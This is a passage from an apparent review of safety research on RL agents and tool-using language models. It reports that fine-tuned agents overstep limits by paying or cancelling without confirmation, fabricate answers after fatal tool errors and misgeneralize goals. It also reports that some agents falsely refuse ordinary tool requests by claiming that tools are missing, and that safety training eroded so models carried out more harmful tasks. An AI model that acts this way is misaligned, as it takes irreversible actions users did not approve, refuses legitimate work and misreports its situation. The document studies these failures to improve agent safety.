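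*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) combines a safety critic, which estimates risk, with two policies. The task policy pursues only the task reward. The recovery policy learns only to reduce the estimated risk, and it takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too dangerous. The critic and the recovery policy learn in advance from recorded accidents, such as runs in which a script steers the agent into the nearest obstacle. The ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on a physical robot. Without the advance training, results on a block-lifting task were much worse. The recordings came from the same environments as the tests, so this is evidence for learning about danger before starting a task, but not for transfer to a new domain.

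In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had evidently detected the danger, but the agent could not escape it. The paper suggests calling a human supervisor when this happens. This is easier for an agent with office tools, because asking the user takes no special skill.

### What demonstrations of one task leave open

Training a critic requires a signal that marks failures. If no one has defined that signal, an agent can try to infer the constraint from the behavior of experts who follow it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed this problem for constraints that many tasks share, such as the rule that a car should avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

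Kim and colleagues developed a method that uses expert demonstrations and the reward for each task. It starts with a guess at the constraint and trains an agent to earn as much reward as that guess allows. It then compares the agent's runs with the expert's. If the agent takes a higher-reward shortcut that the expert passed up, the expert probably had a reason, so the method adds a cost there and trains the agent again.

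Demonstrations of a single task don't provide enough information to infer the constraints. An expert who crosses a maze from one corner to another never enters most of the cells, and the demonstrations would be the same whether a given unvisited cell was a wall or open floor that was not on the way. The method therefore tends to forbid everything the expert did not do.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The robot had ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. The method recovered approximately the real maze when it used all ten tasks together, but with only one task it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Inferring a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten did not work.

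The false walls show the drawback of Millidge's default of treating anything uncertain as bad. In the calendar data, any tool other than `delete_event` is like a cell the expert never entered. Examples of a careful agent removing a cart item without asking are therefore as informative as examples of it asking, because they show where no constraint applies.

The number of tasks needed depends on how strict the safety standard is. To determine the cost of every action in every state, the method needs as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 400 for a maze with 100 cells and four moves, and each expert must have given up some reward to stay safe. If it is enough to be safe on average, over tasks drawn from the same source as the training tasks, the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and the square of the length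 of a run. This result is more encouraging, but it does not cover a move from a shop to a calendar, because those tasks do not come from the same source. The maze experiment also used the same ten tasks for training and testing, so it does not measure performance on new tasks, and the quadcopter students did worse on new targets after training on thirty.

### Penalties that need no list of dangers

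Other researchers try to do without specific dangers by penalizing any action that closes off options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β · d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state and β sets the weight. With a suitable β, an agent walks around a vase because the detour costs little, but it still breaks eggs for an omelette because there is no other way to earn that reward. Their measure, relative reachability, is

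d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, |S| is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a disk has ten possible states, all reachable. A deletion that makes one of them permanently unreachable has a penalty of 0.1, and wiping the disk, which makes nine unreachable, has a penalty of 0.9. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both actions the maximum penalty of 1.

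In one grid world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Scores ranged from 0 for the unsafe path to 1 for the safe one. Agents with no penalty or with the simpler measure scored 0, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. A shop agent with this baseline might block a colleague's legitimate changes to a record. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt then put it back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems.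 Krakovna and colleagues note that this baseline is still imperfect, because a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, and spilling coffee doesn't count as damage when compared with a crash.

These agents did not need a list of dangers, but the researchers still used knowledge of what the designers wanted to tune them. For each grid world, they chose the β that scored best on a measure of desired behavior hidden from the agent. They also computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds.

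Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, looks at how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that one other goal can be enough:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)|

Q₁(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get for the other goal after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The other goal can be arbitrary. To create one, the researchers let an agent move at random, trained a network to compress its observations into a single number, and used that number as the reward.

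They tested this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, spread and die. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, describes side effects as a large and unsolved problem in RL. Agents earn rewards for creating or removing certain cells and lose no reward for destroying green ones. On a task with randomly appearing cells, the penalized agent caused 39% of an ordinary agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. On three other tasks, it caused between 28% and about 75% of the ordinary agent's side effects.

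Those figures come from the levels the agents had trained on. In a separate test, side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels, although some settings still helped when every run used a new level. When the penalty was high enough, the agent stopped moving, much as the cautious version of Falcon3-3B almost stopped using tools.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from the order of events. They train a classifier to put pairs of recorded events in chronological order. If intact grass always comes before trampled grass, the change is probably irreversible. A closed door comes before an open one about as often as after, which suggests that opening a door is reversible. The agent then rejects actions that look too hard to reverse. In a grid world called Turf, it spoiled no grass, although nobody had told it that grass mattered.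 The method needs data in which people or agents sometimes undo the reversible changes. If nobody in a set of office records restores an archived email, archiving will look as permanent as deletion.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out two further weaknesses of the classifier. It looks at a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss changes that take longer to reverse, and its single threshold needs retuning for each environment. The paper replaces the classifier with a running estimate of reversibility and adds an operation that rolls the agent back. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier to decide when a robot should call for help. That classifier checks the state the robot is already in, whereas a shop agent has to ask before it cancels the order.

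### When skill survives and the goal does not

In the work on critics and penalties, the researchers chose what the agent should avoid and built it into the training or the filter. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether an agent learns to pursue what its developers reward. They used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

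"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every original training level, just as the tool rule and the consequence rule fit the same calendar data. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. A few calendar conversations with a trash folder or a payment tool might likewise distinguish the three rules. But this may take more variety than in the game, because irreversible actions, unlike the coin, don't always look the same.

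Agents in CoinRun did keep avoiding obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the level and forfeits the coin, so avoiding them was part of the skill that carried over. This fits the prediction from the theory debate that agents learn caution about accidents that spoil their own task.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, which estimated future reward. Its estimates rose near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had learned two different wrong goals. This is evidence against assuming that a separate judge will generalize correctly where the policy doesn't. Safety critics and the approval of tool calls by a second model both rely on that assumption. However, the CoinRun critic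 was trained with rewards in only one place, and a safety critic trained on many kinds of failure has better data.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that reached the intended goal by continuing to learn on the changed levels without reward. An agent can therefore find evidence in the new environment that two goals no longer coincide.

### New dynamics, sensors and dangers

The strictest test of transfer allows no practice in the new task or domain. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls generalizing under this condition zero-shot RL. Srinivasan and colleagues' robot did not face this test because it kept learning during the new task. The agents in *SPiDR* (2025) came closer, since they learned only in simulation and then satisfied their safety constraints on two real robots. However, only the physics changed, while the task and the danger stayed the same.

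Two papers extend the problem to other settings. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers systems in which one part drives the next. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that adapt to a task from their recent history, without further changes to the network. The second setting is the closest of these to a language-model agent with a new tool.

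Each safeguard breaks down differently when something other than the reward changes:

| Safeguard | The dynamics change | The sensors or actions change | The meaning of "unsafe" changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | Its risk estimates may be wrong | It needs retraining | It keeps blocking the old failures |
| Inferred constraint | It marks the same states, but the agent must relearn how to avoid them | It needs retraining | It keeps forbidding the old states |
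| Side-effect penalty | The formula still applies, but the agent must relearn what it can reach | The agent must relearn what it can reach | It still penalizes losses that nobody minds |

Text helps most when the sensors or actions change. A critic that takes joint angles as input can't use a camera image, but a language model reads the description of a new tool as text, like any other description. The agent can also learn from the description how the environment will respond before it makes its first call. A robot learns that it can fall from its own falls or recorded ones, whereas a shop agent can read that cancelled orders can't be restored. If the description omits this, the agent has to learn it from its own or recorded mistakes, as the robot does, but without a safe place to practice.

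What counts as unsafe is less clear from text, especially when the danger lies in the request. The costs and penalties in these experiments depend on what the agent does to its surroundings, so a side-effect penalty would discourage a cancellation equally whether the account owner or a thief requested it.

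## A controlled test: confirmation habits taught on one set of tools, tested on another

In the robot simulations and grid worlds, researchers could count every unsafe act because they had defined the hazards themselves. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a similar environment for language models with office and shopping tools. They trained small models to ask before deleting meetings or sending emails, then tested them on shopping tools that were not used in training. The main model became better at shopping but also more likely to pay without asking.

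### Checking a run against the tools' declared effects

Every tool in EffectWorld carries a label with one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule of conduct:

| Effect | Office tools | Shopping tools | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure: computes a result from its inputs | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Estimate delivery | Don't call it if the value is already known |
| Read: looks at stored data | Find events, list emails | Search products, look up an order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
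| Write: makes a correctable change | Create or move an event | Add to cart, change a delivery address | Read the current state first |
| Destructive: makes a permanent change | Delete an event, send an email | Place an order, cancel an order, refund | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

The label also records whether a tool is idempotent, meaning calling it twice with the same arguments has the same result as calling it once. Moving a meeting is idempotent, but sending an email is not. Finally, the label lists what the tool reads and changes, which is called its footprint. For example, `update_event` reads and changes one event, while `find_events` can read any event.

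A program called the replay verifier uses these labels to check a run. It repeats the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the world and looks for destructive calls that the user did not confirm, repeated writes that are not idempotent, and writes to anything the agent had not read. Suppose the agent moves a meeting and emails the guests. The move passes if an earlier `find_events` call read that meeting, and fails if the agent guessed the meeting's number. The email passes only if the agent proposed it and the user agreed beforehand.

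The verifier does not rely on a model to judge whether the agent was careful. It also avoids a weakness of Slutzky and colleagues' customer-records experiment, in which a warning counted as an error if its wording differed from the teacher's.

The user is a script that agrees to every proposal it recognizes, even one about the wrong meeting. A confirmation therefore shows that the agent asked, but not that it asked about the right thing. The success criteria partly make up for this, because a run succeeds only if it reaches the goal, reports the required facts, changes nothing else and breaks none of the safety rules.

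### Training in the office, testing in the shop

The office has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. A generator produces nine kinds of office task, each with an efficient solution, and the models learned from those solutions through SFT. Three of the nine include a confirmation: cancelling an event, moving an event and notifying the guests, and replying to an email.

The shop has 17 tools, which share no name, argument or object type with the office tools. Its 547 test tasks range from price checks to buying, cancelling and refunding. In some, the agent should do nothing irreversible, for instance because an order has already shipped.

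In both settings, the system prompt contained the same five policies, one of which was to confirm before any irreversible action. These models could read their rules, whereas Slutzky and colleagues' students had to infer theirs from demonstrations. But the models still had to recognize which unfamiliar tools the confirmation policy applied to. In the main version of the experiment, they couldn't see the effect labels, so they had to judge from each tool's name, description and parameters.

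Kovalenko and Redchych used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, for most of their analysis. They left its original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights. The training data combined 5,976 office conversations with about 15,000 conversations from public tool-use datasets.

### More skill, fewer questions

Before this training, Qwen3-4B was careless in the office and fairly careful in the shop. It asked before two thirds of office deletions but rarely before sending an email. Training reversed the pattern:

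| Qwen3-4B | Office, before | Office, after | Shop, before | Shop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 52.6% | 99.2% | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls | 94 in 498 tasks | Almost none | 7 in 547 tasks | 24 in 547 tasks |
| Tasks with unrelated changes | 10.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Unnecessary calls per task | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Output tokens per task | 280 | 111 | 336 | 121 |

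The efficiency gains carried over to the shop, where the trained model used about a third of the output tokens and made fewer unnecessary calls. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in success rate is 3.3 to 13.2 percentage points. An unconfirmed payment counts as a failure, so the higher success rate already accounts for missed confirmations. Kovalenko and Redchych give no interval for the rise from 7 to 24.

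The difference may have arisen because the training data showed economy more often than confirmation. Every office solution was economical, with the efficient plans averaging 2.11 calls, compared with 4.52 for the wasteful plans for the same tasks, but only a minority included confirmation. A model that has learned to take fewer steps may skip confirmation questions as well as unnecessary calls.

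A similar problem appeared when customers wanted to change a delivery address, which requires the agent to look up the order first. Success on this task fell from 88% to between 38% and 45% in the two main trained versions because they skipped the lookup. The headline results come from the version trained on a filtered selection of the public data. The other version, trained on the unfiltered data, made 37 unconfirmed calls.

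Purchases account for more than half of the filtered version's 24 unconfirmed calls. The original model succeeded in 75% of the tasks that asked it to buy an item. The two trained versions succeeded in 21% to 39%, and paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks. In one run, the agent confirmed a purchase correctly, then placed the order twice more after the scripted user rejected the wording of its final answer.

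The filtered version did much better on refunds, succeeding in 86% of the tasks that involved refunding a delivered order, and it could succeed only by asking first. It therefore usually asked before one unfamiliar irreversible action but mostly didn't before another. Under a strict tool rule, where the agent asks only before using the office tools it trained on, it would not have asked before either. The word rule would explain why it mostly didn't ask before purchases, since `place_order` has no alarming word in its name, but it explains the refunds only if the model had come to treat "refund" as alarming.

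Training on confirmation did not teach the model to ask other kinds of questions, even in office tasks. In a harder set of these tasks, some requests gave a first name that two contacts shared. The system prompt required the agent to ask when information was missing, but neither the original model nor any trained version asked which person the user meant. The unfiltered version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 such tasks.

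### The other models

Kovalenko and Redchych gave three smaller models the same training. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B.

The increases are large, but the counts before training are hard to interpret. The original models solved only 8% to 14% of the shopping tasks, and a model that seldom reaches payment has few chances to pay without asking. Phi-4-mini made well under one call per task, often because it described a call in prose instead of making it. Qwen3-4B already solved most of the tasks before training, so it gives a much cleaner comparison of caution before and after.

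For the smaller models, success in the office did not guarantee caution in the shop. After training, Qwen3-1.7B and Falcon3-3B each solved 99% of the office tasks, and Phi-4-mini solved 69%. In the shop, Qwen3-1.7B solved 54%, Falcon3-3B solved 35% and Phi-4-mini solved 40%.

### Attempted repairs and their costs

Kovalenko and Redchych tried several changes to the training. Some aimed at confirmation, and others aimed at different faults but affected confirmation anyway:

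| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shopping success | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 |
| Main training, filtered data | 82.6% | 24 |
| Effects in descriptions, some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Declines when a tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
| Near-miss declines | 73.9% | 64 |
| Main training, continued for 300 steps | 83.7% | 24 |
| Preference training | 67.1% | 5 |

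Most of these versions come from a single training run, and the count can vary widely between runs. Training with negative preference optimization, another of the methods, led to 16 unconfirmed calls with one random seed and 53 with another. A change from 24 to 19 is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

That small change came from the repair aimed most directly at transfer. The researchers added each tool's effect to its description, similar to what annotations allow in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. They also replaced the tool names in a third of the office conversations with one of two sets of synonyms, to make the model less likely to tie asking for confirmation to particular names. The share of purchases with a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the overall reduction in safety violations was not statistically significant. We can't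 tell whether the new descriptions or the new names helped, because the researchers changed both together.

The next two repairs dealt with a different fault, which came from the public data. About 780 of the public conversations contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on them, the model made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple requests from a public benchmark, each supplied with one suitable tool. The original model had made a call on all 400. In 255 of those answers, the trained model said it had no access to a tool that was in its list. All the office scores still looked excellent. Filtering out the refusals fixed this, but the model then tended to use tools that did not suit the request, so the researchers set out to teach it when to decline.

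Kovalenko and Redchych removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office training tasks and made a short decline the correct answer. Qwen3-4B then made 0.37 fewer calls per shopping task, but its unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 24 to 42. They describe the result as if "decline" had generalized to "do less". A model that does less may skip asking for confirmation and still make the payment.

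The smaller models instead made fewer tool calls. Phi-4-mini's calls per shopping task fell from 1.96 to 1.01, and Falcon3-3B almost stopped using the shop's tools. Qwen3-1.7B's shopping success fell from 53.6% to 45.9%. All three committed fewer safety violations because they acted less. The same kind of training example thus raised the violation count in the largest model and lowered it in the smaller ones, without evidence that any of them had become more careful about consequences.

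This repair also failed at its original purpose. Qwen3-4B's rate of correct declines on the public benchmark stayed at 75.0%. The model had learned to decline when a tool was absent, but the benchmark offers an unsuitable tool instead.

The near-miss repair trained the model on that situation directly. The researchers took public requests, removed the tools that could serve them and offered similar tools that could not. For example, a request for a company's external rate of return might come with a tool that calculates internal rate of return. They kept the cases that the original model declined and trained on its answers. Correct declines on the benchmark rose to 89.6%, about the same as the original model's 88.8%.

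In the shop, however, unconfirmed destructive calls rose to 64. Success on purchases fell from 32% to 7%, and on refunds of delivered orders from 86% to 5%, because the model acted without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the examples made the model better at choosing between calling a suitable tool and declining an unsuitable one, but less likely to ask for confirmation before acting. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the drop in refund success, since the model had mostly handled refunds well before.

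Preference training produced the most careful version. It uses pairs of possible next turns after the same history h: a good turn y⁺, such as asking about a deletion, and a bad turn y⁻, such as deleting at once. The method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | h) / π₀(y⁺ | h)) − log(π(y⁻ | h) / π₀(y⁻ | h))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the good turn more probable relative to the bad one than π₀ did. The researchers combined this loss with ordinary training on good examples.

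This version made 5 unconfirmed destructive calls, slightly fewer than the original model, but its shopping success was 16.6 points lower than that of the version given the same amount of extra ordinary training. Asking questions is unlikely to have caused the loss, because the scripted user agrees to proposals. The training pairs covered 18 classes of mistake, including wrong arguments and wasteful calls, and at most 400 of the 7,580 pairs dealt with unconfirmed destructive actions.

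Some of the other pairs may have caused the damage. A related method, unlikelihood training, used the same pairs to make bad turns less likely. Success on adding several items to the cart fell from 96% to 30%, apparently because the training had penalized handling items one at a time. No version was trained on the confirmation pairs alone, so the experiment did not measure how much, if at all, confirmation by itself would lower task success.

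Another variant suggests that confirmation and success may not have to trade off. It applied unlikelihood training only to needless refusals and reached 87.8% shopping success with 16 unconfirmed calls, better on both measures than continued ordinary training. But it declined only 36.2% of the benchmark requests that no offered tool could serve.

Instructions can also make agents more careful but less likely to complete their tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus on 115 tasks, with a prompt that told the agent to stop and ask before making external changes or changing a target the user had not named. The prompt reduced the study's main measure of side effects by 52% to 71% and lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. A drop in completion of roughly the size seen in preference training can therefore occur in much larger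 models, although these tasks and scores differ from EffectWorld's.

### Attached to names, or a weakened habit

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models attached confirmation to the names of the office tools. A habit that narrow would not carry over to the shop, which would explain why caution did not improve there. But it should have left the shop's count near 7. Since the count rose to 24, the training must also have reduced the caution the models already had.

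The original model already tended to ask before purchases, and narrow training may have weakened that habit. Results on familiar tools support this explanation. In some of the harder office tasks, the user wanted to reply to a person who had never written. The original model handled 75% of these correctly. The filtered version handled 19% correctly, and when it failed, it tended to write to someone anyway. The office tools had kept their names, so unfamiliar names can't explain the drop.

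The near-miss repair supports the same conclusion. It replaced 1,500 public conversations and kept every office confirmation, yet the shop's unconfirmed calls rose from 24 to 64. Public conversations made up about 71% of the training examples, and in the filtered data every one of them contained a tool call. Kovalenko and Redchych note that public datasets do not record a call's effects, which makes it hard to count the irreversible calls made without asking first. The model could have learned to ask before using office tools and to call everything else directly. Both readings would then be partly right, because the names would matter mainly for distinguishing the two parts of the data.

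Agent training can also weaken caution when the tools stay the same. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B on retail tasks with a reward that depended only on the final database. They then tested what the agent did when it could not see the user's "yes". The untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and proceeded 18% of the time, while the trained agent proceeded 78% of the time. Unlike EffectWorld's examples, this reward gave no credit for confirmation, so the result is stronger evidence that training can erode the habit than that it did so in EffectWorld.

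Refusal of harmful requests can weaken too. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web tasks. Its success on such tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, but the share of harmful web tasks it carried out also rose, from 23.8% to 61.9%. Greater skill may explain some of this increase, but the share of harmful tasks it refused also fell, from 31.8% to 7.9%. The effect was much smaller in a test of ToolACE, one of the public datasets in EffectWorld's mix. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaked information in 7.3% of simulated scenarios after training on ToolACE, up from 4.6% before.

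Such losses are not inevitable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that most safety gains survived later training. Those gains came from deliberate safety training on agent tasks, which may have made them more durable than Qwen3-4B's existing tendency to ask before buying.

Two findings support the explanation based on tool names. The version with partly renamed tools confirmed more purchases, and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes kept using a tool's old name after it was renamed. But even in the office tasks, the trained habit depended on more than the tool's name. When users wrote that there was no need to ask before cancelling an event, the filtered version completed all of the tasks, while the original model completed about a third.

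The models' small size is one possible reason for the failure, but it does not rule out learning rules that still apply when tools are renamed. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used RL to train an adapter for a Qwen3 model of the same size, rewarding it for following a procedure. They gave the tools names such as `tool_a` and varied which tools were used for the steps. On held-out tests that included unfamiliar names, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. However, the prompts for those tasks described the procedure, whereas a shopping agent has to notice for itself that an action is irreversible.

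EffectWorld's models have at most four billion parameters, and a larger model might connect payments with the confirmation policy more readily. EffectWorld also uses adapters, which Kovalenko and Redchych note generally learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. Training all the weights might therefore teach a broader rule, or it might weaken the original habit further.

They propose renaming every tool in every training conversation, or adding a third training domain, to find out whether confirmation can be tied to effects instead of names. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which describes a system that uses tools to reason about images, already uses a method similar to full renaming: it randomizes tool and parameter names during training and rephrases their descriptions. Full renaming would also help separate the two readings. If the confirmation habit had become tied to the office names, full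 renaming should bring EffectWorld's shopping count down to the original model's 7 or below. If narrow training had eroded the original habit, the count should stay near 24 even when names no longer predict when to ask.

Training a model on the public conversations alone would provide a further check. If its count also rose well above 7, the office tool names could not be the cause, because the model would not have been trained on them.

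## Perturbation tests: changing a tool's name or description

Kovalenko and Redchych changed tool names and descriptions together, whereas a perturbation test changes one thing at a time. The experimenter can change a tool's label while keeping its effect the same, or the reverse. If the agent's caution changes with the label, that suggests it relies on a surface cue, while caution that changes with the effect is evidence that the agent reasons about consequences.

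Combining the two changes gives four tools. Let p(l, e) be the share of runs in which the agent asks before calling the tool, where l is 1 if the name is alarming and e is 1 if the effect is permanent. The agent's sensitivity to labels (L) and to effects (E) is then

L = ½[p(1, 0) − p(0, 0) + p(1, 1) − p(0, 1)]

E = ½[p(0, 1) − p(0, 0) + p(1, 1) − p(1, 0)]

An agent that follows the word rule has L = 1 and E = 0, and one that follows the consequence rule has L = 0 and E = 1. An agent that always asks scores 0 on both, so blanket caution is not rewarded. Because E − L = p(0, 1) − p(1, 0), the two mismatched tools are enough to show which influence is stronger. In the shop, these might be `tidy_order`, which permanently cancels an order, and `purge_preview`, which clears a thumbnail that the program rebuilds.

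Before the first call, an agent knows a tool's effect only from the description, so changing the effect also changes the wording, and "permanently" can be a surface cue just as "delete" can. A stricter test states only the consequence, for example that the warehouse releases the item at once and the customer loses the sale price. Also, when a tool's name and description don't match, the agent has a reason to suspect a mistake. Asking before calling `purge_preview` may therefore be sensible, while calling `tidy_order` without asking is harder to excuse.

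### Names against descriptions

Lv and colleagues tried both kinds of change on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. They trained one copy by SFT and another by RL on 6,050 tasks, then tested both copies on 880 other tasks. The tasks use 12 tools that look up places in Beijing and return coordinates, phone numbers, districts, distances and ticket prices.

In the semantic trap, a familiar tool keeps its name, but its new description rules out the old use, and a new tool takes over that function. `get_adult_cost_by_name`, which calculated ticket prices in training, now handles only service fees, and `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` calculates the prices. Identity erasure replaces a tool's name with a random one, such as `Tool_r6t7`, and leaves the description unchanged. A third test keeps the name of a price tool but changes the discount in its description. Logic inversion reverses the order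 in which tools depend on one another, so a tool that finds a name from a phone number is replaced by one that finds a phone number from a name.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over tools where the researchers changed several tools separately:

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Semantic trap | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
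| Identity erasure | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Changed discount | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Logic inversion | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The RL model followed tool descriptions better than the SFT model. Its performance did not drop when the discount changed, and dropped only a little when a tool's name was replaced with a random one. In the semantic trap, the rate of calls to the old tool was 3.7% before training, 17.7% after SFT and 3.8% after RL. Both trained models failed under logic inversion, often following the order they had learned even though the documentation stated the new one.

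Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT models rely on names more as training goes on, but their results are less regular. The SFT model's calls to the old tool peaked at 24.2% after 200 steps and fell to 17.7% by step 800. The RL model declined more steadily, keeping 89% of its normal accuracy in the semantic trap at step 40 and 75% at the end, although it solved more tasks overall. The untrained model already depended on names, and RL largely removed that dependence. Identity erasure lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 24% from its normal level, compared with 21% for the SFT model.

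The researchers suggest that SFT taught the model to disregard results, because every result in its demonstrations confirmed the action before it, while the RL agent encountered errors and lost reward if it ignored them. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in learning rate and number of steps, among other things, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The pattern does not depend on the simulation, since it reappeared when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live mapping service and retrained both models.

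Individual runs show that a model can mention a tool's new effect in its reasoning but still answer according to the old one. In one semantic trap, under its new description, the distance tool always returned the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, as a constant for testing connections. The agent wrote that it would use this fixed distance, called the tool, and gave the result, 300, as its answer to a question about two other places. In another run, the SFT model wrote that the discount factor was now 0.1 and divided 18.8 by it, but gave 94, the result of dividing by 0.2, a factor from its training.

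Calling a tool by the wrong name produces an error. After one tool was renamed `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the SFT model often made invalid calls, and its accuracy fell to 66.9%. The semantic trap is closer to a safety problem because the old tool still runs and returns a believable result. An agent that calls `delete_event` on a calendar that no longer has a trash folder would also get no error.

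The 12 tools only retrieve or calculate information, so the worst outcome is a wrong answer. The experiment measures competence and can't show whether a model would read a warning about permanent deletion more carefully than a note about ticket prices.

### Learning when to stop

Lv and colleagues also ran a fatal-error test, in which a necessary tool fails and no other tool can replace it, so the agent should tell the user that the task can't be done. The untrained model did this in 12.2% of cases and the SFT model, after 800 steps, in 0.2%. In one run, the SFT model's output gave a distance of 10,343.2 meters as the result of a calculation with the tool that had just failed.

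The RL model usually noticed the failure but still tended to invent an answer, such as a distance of 10,000 meters assumed "for the sake of this exercise". Its training reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for correct format. Because every training task had an answer, stopping never earned the 0.8. The model's ability to notice a problem transferred to the new situation, but it had not learned how to act on what it noticed.

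To repair the SFT model, the researchers developed perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They replace a share α of the clean demonstrations with altered ones:

D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

G makes three kinds of alteration. It can insert an unexpected result, such as a notice that a tool is obsolete, followed by a corrected call. It can insert a fatal error followed by a refusal. Or it can reword tool names and documentation. With α = 0.3 and 800 training steps, the researchers tested each kind alone and all three together. The first three columns give the change in accuracy relative to tests without perturbations, and "tool redirection" means that a tool fails and its error message names a replacement:

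| Altered examples | Semantic trap | Tool redirection | Logic inversion | Refusals after fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected results | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors with refusals | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

Some of these losses differ from the paper's detailed results, so they are best compared with one another. For logic inversion after ordinary SFT, the loss is 28% in this comparison, but the detailed results imply about 52%.

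Almost all of the rise in refusals came from the examples of refusal. Rewording the tools made the model much better at following descriptions, and unexpected results taught it to recover from errors, but neither taught it to refuse. This suggests that even an agent that reads documentation well may need separate training on what to do when the documentation describes a danger.

The study gives no refusal rate for solvable tasks, so the 99.6% could partly reflect a tendency to give up too easily. Tool redirection tasks also begin with an error but remain solvable. The model trained on all three kinds of example lost only 5.3% of its accuracy on them, so it can't have been refusing after every error. The model trained only on refusals lost 36.5%, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it refused those tasks or answered them wrongly.

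The published refusal rates for the repaired models also cover only broken tools. The researchers had a second kind of impossible task, in which the user's request lacks necessary information, but do not report how the repaired models handled it. The models may have learned to stop only when a tool is broken, just as Qwen3-4B learned in EffectWorld to stop when a tool was missing but not when it was unsuitable. This habit also has little to do with refusing harmful requests, because every user in these tests asks an ordinary question.

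### Hiding the names during training

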